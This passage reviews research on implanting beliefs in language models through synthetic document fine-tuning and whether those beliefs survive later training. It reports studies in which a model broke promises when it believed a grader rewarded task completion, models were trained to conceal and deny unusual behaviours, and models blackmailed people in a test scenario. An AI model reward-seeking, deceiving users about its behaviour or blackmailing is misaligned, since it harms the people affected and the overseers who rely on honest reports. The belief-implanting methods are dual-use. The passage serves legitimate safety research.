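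There is good evidence that adding random words to the first stage didn't hurt learning of the new data. The model that had first learned strings reached 98.1% on the APPS training problems with the random words, compared with 5.4% without them. Its accuracy on unseen GSM8K problems also rose, from 19.1% to 27.1%. For the models that had first learned PopQA or TriviaQA, random words made little difference to how well they learned the later training data.

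Chen and colleagues also report higher scores with mixing on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the scores range from 17.5% to 27.0%, and guessing among the test's four options would give 25%, so these scores are weak evidence about general ability. The runs with knowledge text in the later stage gave the largest gains on the quiz sets, but the paper doesn't report their accuracy on the later data. It is therefore unclear whether the model learned the new facts as well as it did without mixing while keeping nearly 90% of the old ones.

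## What the results predict for implanted beliefs

In most experiments on forgetting, a model learns many isolated facts, each stated in a few words. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it usually learns one claim from thousands of documents, often one that is implausible given what the model already learned. These differences may limit how well the results predict whether implanted beliefs will last.

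### How researchers implant a belief

Slocum and colleagues start from several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including supporting reasons and consequences. A language model uses this description to list document types, such as academic papers and news articles. It then generates ideas for each type, writes full documents, and criticises and revises them. The researchers use LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document begins with a short tag that is excluded from the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the model mentions the claim too readily when answering unrelated questions.

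Other recipes use fewer documents or leave out the web pages. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trains a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of 25 claims, with one pass over 10,000 documents per copy. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-14B for one pass on sets of about 40,000 documents, without web pages. Each set contains 13 to 14 million tokens, and one pass takes about 2,500 steps at 16 documents per step.

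Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used such documents to test whether models do what they believe an automated grader will reward. They took a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of it on opposite claims about the grader. The copy trained on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task broke an explicit promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty.

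Højmark and colleagues implanted the beliefs in each checkpoint separately and tested each checkpoint without further training, so forgetting was not a concern. Later training could make a model forget an implanted belief if the belief is implanted before chat training, or if the model is released for others to fine-tune.

### How this differs from teaching factoids

Chen and colleagues repeated each factoid in a single wording until the model had memorised it. In one-pass training, the model sees each document once but encounters the claim thousands of times, in different wordings and alongside its consequences. A document about ovens wearing out faster at 450°F also supports the claim that cakes bake at that temperature, whereas random strings don't support one another.

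Slocum and colleagues added web pages to stop the model from bringing up the claim where it doesn't belong, not to make the belief last. The pages could still help or hurt retention depending on the later data, as knowledge-rich text in the first stage did for Chen and colleagues.

The tag may also weaken the implanted belief. When Nutter and colleagues added a tag to their documents, the behaviour they were trying to instil weakened by about 13 points out of 100. If the model ties what it learns partly to the tag, a belief will be weaker in ordinary conversation, where there is no tag, even before any later training.

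Implanting a belief with LoRA limits the disturbance to the model's other knowledge. LoRA doesn't necessarily protect the belief itself, because a later training stage may update all the weights.

### Conflict with what the model already knew

Chen and colleagues chose facts that their models had not learned, but many implanted claims contradict something the model has learned well. Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 false claims into four classes by how plausible they should be to the model.

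| Class | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No reports either way |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports that contradict it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that counts against it |
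| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics |

Beliefs in the first three classes mostly survived direct challenges. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false, had it look for errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Beliefs in egregious claims were less robust. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as an error in a text.

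In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained linear probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

Forgetting is harder to measure for claims about events after the cutoff, because the unmodified model often agrees with these claims already. Most of the real events were surprising, and the implanted claims are that these events did not happen. A model that had completely lost such a belief might still agree with it, so retention has to be measured against the model's answers before the first stage.

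### Predictions from the factoid experiments

A belief taught through varied documents should outlast one taught through a repeated sentence, because a model that can recall a claim in many ways should still recall it after losing some of them. Slocum and colleagues compared documents with simple paraphrases of the world description and found that variety was a major reason why beliefs carried over to new tasks. But this comparison involved no later training, and in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment the style of the first fact made no clear difference to whether the model retained it. Variety may make a belief stronger at first without making the model forget it more slowly.

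Later training on facts should damage implanted beliefs more than later training on chat or code. This is the least secure prediction, because Chen and colleagues' results support it only weakly. Similarity of subject is probably a better guide to the damage, as the experiment with invented places suggests. For the cake claim, the riskiest later data might then be other texts about cooking, even if they never mention an oven temperature. Implanting several beliefs one after another could also be risky, because each new set of documents resembles the last in style.

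A higher learning rate in the later stage should weaken the belief more because it moves the weights further, but none of the learning-rate sweeps tested recall of fine-tuned facts. If the later stage uses LoRA at a modest learning rate, the effect on a belief may be too small to detect, since the general scores of models trained with LoRA hardly changed with the learning rate in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

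Replaying a few of the documents should preserve or restore much of the belief. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, replaying a few random strings protected many others, at least when the later data were not facts. Replay should work even better for a belief, since 1% of 40,000 documents is 400 documents that all support the same claim. But the result would be harder to interpret, because 400 documents might be enough to implant the belief from scratch. A fair test would use the same 400 documents to train a second model that never held the belief, and count only the difference between the two models as evidence that some of the original belief survived.

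If the belief disappears early in later training, it may partly return without any replay. Palit and colleagues saw old facts partly recover this way when all the new answers came from a narrow range. Answers in ordinary chat and code vary more widely, so the belief may not collapse and recover in this way. A single implanted claim would also be a poor test, because researchers can identify a shift common to many facts only by averaging over them.

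Finally, probes may detect the belief after the model's answers stop showing it, as they did for grammar rules in the study by Luo and colleagues. This depends on what the probe measures. Slocum and colleagues train truth probes on unrelated true and false statements to test whether the model represents a claim like a true one. Such a probe would find no belief in a model that remembered everything in the documents about 450°F cakes but represented it all as fiction.

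### Whether a stored truth makes the false belief fade faster

A false belief has to stay ahead of the true one, which the model learned from far more text. Define the margin as the log-probability of the implanted answer minus that of its strongest rival. If training adds a gain $G$ to a margin that started at $m_0$, and the share of the gain that survives after $t$ further steps is $R(t)$, the margin is

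$$m(t) = m_0 + G\,R(t).$$

The model changes its answer when $R(t)$ falls to $-m_0/G$. A new fact might start slightly behind its rivals, say at $m_0 = -1$, while a false claim starts far behind the truth, say at $m_0 = -5$. The table shows what happens if both gains follow the line from the earlier OLMo example, $R(t) = 0.25\,\log_{10}(25{,}000/t)$. The margins are invented and the line comes from pretraining, so only the comparison between the rows is informative.

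| Implanted answer | Margin before | Gain | Margin after | Share of the gain it can lose | Steps until the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | −1 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 7,900 |
| False claim, same gain | −5 | 8 | 3 | 38% | 79 |
| False claim, same final margin | −5 | 12 | 7 | 58% | 540 |

The false claim fails much sooner than the new fact, even though its gain fades no faster. Training it until its final margin matches the new fact's makes it last longer, but it still fails sooner because more of its margin comes from the fading gain.

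The later data may also push the model back toward the truth, as web text with ordinary recipes would for the cake claim. A penalty on changes in behaviour would have the same effect if its reference model dates from before the implanting.

There is good reason to doubt that the truth has this much of an advantage. The calculation assumes that the true belief survives implanting unchanged and returns when the false one weakens. But after implanting, Slocum and colleagues' truth probes usually classed the implanted belief as true and the original as false. Training on later data that never mention the subject doesn't directly push the model to reverse either change. In the interference account, the damage to a belief depends on how the new updates overlap with it, not on whether there is a competing true belief.

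A false claim can also have more support than a new fact. The training documents give reasons for it, which the models often cited in debates to persuade their opponent. A claim about cakes is connected to what the model has learned about baking, while a fact about an invented person may be connected to little more than a name.

Faster failure seems more likely for egregious claims, which start at the greatest disadvantage, than for claims about recent events. But if a model's answers about one class of claims fail sooner, its beliefs in those claims may not be fading faster. Testing this requires measuring the margin directly, not just counting answers.

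### Belief in an invented company after further training

Nutter and colleagues measured an implanted belief before and after further training, although they were studying a different question. Their documents describe PRISM-4, an AI model from a company called Nexus Research, both invented. In each set of documents, PRISM-4 has one of four unusual behaviours, such as caring strongly about animal welfare. After training models on the documents, the researchers trained them to conceal the behaviour, for instance by denying it when a user pressed them. They used either supervised fine-tuning on good examples or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from good and bad examples.

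They tested belief with questions such as whether Nexus Research is real or fictional, in seven wordings and with three system prompts, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The table gives the average probability of "real", in per cent, for an existing chat model trained on the documents in the usual way.

| Model and entities | Before documents | After documents | After KTO | After supervised fine-tuning |
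|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, PRISM-4 and Nexus Research | 25 | 95 | 96 | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B, real entities | 93 | 90 | 93 | 74 |
| Qwen3-14B, other invented entities | 6 | 59 | 47 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM-4 and Nexus Research | 39 | 95 | 95 | 72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, real entities | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, other invented entities | 17 | 71 | 62 | 36 |

The belief survived KTO almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning removed 78% of the gain in Qwen and 40% in Llama.

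The documents also made the models more likely to call unrelated things real, which affects these scores. Qwen's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also reports that models trained on documents about a single claim became worse at telling real entities from invented ones. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen became more sceptical even about real entities, and this scepticism could explain part of its apparent loss of belief.

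A second measurement suggests that most of the loss was specific to the implanted entities. Nutter and colleagues sampled answers in the models' own words and used another model to judge them. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen still called real entities real 95% of the time, but the rate at which it called the implanted entities real fell from 98% to 49%. For Llama, the rate for implanted entities fell from 97% to 84%. The uncertainty in these numbers after fine-tuning is about 23 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. Only five test phrases covered the implanted entities, and all of them referred to the same company or its AI model.

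Linear probes provide poor evidence for the prediction that a belief can outlast the answers. For Qwen, the average probe score of the implanted entities was 47 before training on the documents, 54 after it and 57 after supervised fine-tuning. The score did not fall even though the answers changed greatly, which seems to fit the prediction, but the probe had never clearly detected the belief. After supervised fine-tuning, real entities scored 75 and other invented entities 49, so the implanted ones were still closer to the invented ones.

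### Why the concealment stage is not a clean test

The later data in this experiment are related to the documents. About 1,200 of the 2,800 KTO examples and 1,000 of the 4,100 supervised fine-tuning examples are transcripts that show the trained behaviour. These transcripts repeat part of what the documents taught, in a different format, and help the model keep the behaviour. Other examples teach the model to deny that it behaves unusually, which could work against beliefs about PRISM-4.

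Whether the behaviour persists or fades doesn't show whether the model still believes the documents. Nutter and colleagues scored the behaviour with six yes-or-no questions about each response. In Qwen, supervised fine-tuning raised the average score from 61 to 75 out of 100, while belief in the entities collapsed. KTO lowered the score to 51 but left the belief intact.

The difference between KTO and supervised fine-tuning also has several possible causes besides the training method. Supervised fine-tuning used twice the learning rate, more than twice as many tokens and a smaller share of replay, each of which should increase forgetting.

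### Ordinary post-training after the documents

Another experiment by Nutter and colleagues is more relevant to developers. They trained all the weights of the base version of Qwen3-14B on the animal-welfare documents, mixed with an equal amount of educational web text. They then trained it on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. A control model had the same training, but with web text in place of the documents.

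After the later training stage, the model put the probability that PRISM-4 and Nexus Research were real at 94% or higher, compared with 53% in the control. So even if it had been certain before that stage, it kept at least 87% of its gain over the control. This is good evidence that an implanted belief can last through a long stage of largely unrelated training.

A belief can weaken substantially while its probability stays near 100%. A fall from 99.9% to 94% is only about six percentage points, but it reduces the natural logarithm of the odds from 6.9 to 2.8. The belief was also easy to hold because the model knew no facts about Nexus Research that contradicted it. The result may not extend to beliefs that conflict with what the model already knows, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F, let alone to a new law of gravity.

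The behaviour was weaker than the belief. It scored 46, compared with 29 in the control and 66 in a model that trained on the documents after the chat data. Forgetting could explain the lower score, or the behaviour may develop less strongly in a model that has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

Nutter and colleagues also tested Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that Cho and colleagues had trained on ordinary text mixed with documents about an AI system's principles. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, Cho and colleagues had found a blackmail rate of 0% before the later training stages, compared with 19% for a control model. After supervised fine-tuning, Nutter and colleagues measured 31.5% for the model trained on the documents and 37% for the control. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 45%. The documents still had some effect but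 no longer prevented blackmail. This result concerns values rather than factual beliefs, and the two groups' measurements may not be fully comparable.

### Adding the weight changes instead of training in sequence

Nutter and colleagues' main technique, grafting, provides a less direct test. They train the base model on the documents and add the resulting weight change, $\Delta$, to a finished chat model. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights before and after the developer's own post-training, then

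$$\theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = (\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta) + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The first bracket on the right-hand side is a base model with the belief. The second is the weight change that real post-training produced in a model without the belief. Testing the grafted model therefore shows whether that change would disturb the belief.

Post-training seems to do little harm to implanted beliefs. Grafted versions of Qwen and Llama gave the invented entities a 98% chance of being real. With five false claims implanted in Qwen, the grafted models expressed the false belief 82% of the time, compared with 10% for the untrained model and 93% for models trained on the documents after post-training. The second-order account of forgetting offers a possible explanation, which is that post-training may move the weights a long way but mostly in directions that barely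 change the loss on the documents.

In real sequential training, the belief would change the gradients from the first step, so the weights would take a different path. Grafting also works better for some things a model can learn than for others. When Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on chats containing harmful advice, the grafted model showed almost none of the broad misalignment that such training usually causes. The misalignment appeared only when they multiplied the weight change by 2.5 or 3.

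### An experiment that would test the predictions

None of these experiments varies both the later data and the learning rate while tracking the same belief. Such an experiment could be built from existing materials. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* has a bank of about 10,000 false claims, sorted into the same four classes and each paired with a true counterpart. The bank also has 200 to 500 documents for each claim.

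Researchers could choose 40 claims from each class and use 500 documents for each claim, for a total of 80,000 documents. A pilot run would have to confirm that 500 documents are enough to implant a claim. Researchers could then follow the method of Højmark and colleagues and train two copies of a model, one on the false version of half the claims and the true version of the rest, and the other on the reverse. Comparing the copies would cancel changes that affect both versions of a claim alike, such as a growing reluctance to call anything real.

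Two more models would allow the comparisons with factoids. One would learn the same false claims from repeated sentences. The other would learn new facts that don't contradict anything the model already knows, using equally varied documents.

For the later stage, the researchers could use chat, code, mathematics, quiz questions and synthetic documents about other claims, after removing every passage that mentions a subject covered in the first stage. Learning rates of 0.000005, 0.00002 and 0.00008 would bracket the one that Nutter and colleagues used for their documents. Five datasets, three rates and two copies make 30 runs for the main comparison. The researchers should compare the runs both after equal numbers of steps and at equal loss on the later data.

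Tests before and after the first stage, and then after 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 later steps, would catch an early collapse and show whether the decline follows the logarithm of the number of steps. At each point, the researchers would measure:

- the margin between the false answer and the true one
- answers to open questions, and whether the model uses the claim in practical tasks
- whether the model still defends the claim when a user challenges it
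- one probe for truth and another for the content of the claim
- how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appear when researchers decode the model's intermediate activations into words, a measure that *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* introduces

At the end, they would briefly retrain each model on documents about half of the claims and test it on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did with biographies. In separate runs, they would replay 1% of the documents during the later stage and include a control model that had never trained on the other 99%.

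With 40 claims in each class, a retention rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The experiment could therefore detect a large difference between recent events and egregious falsehoods, but would need more claims to detect a small one.
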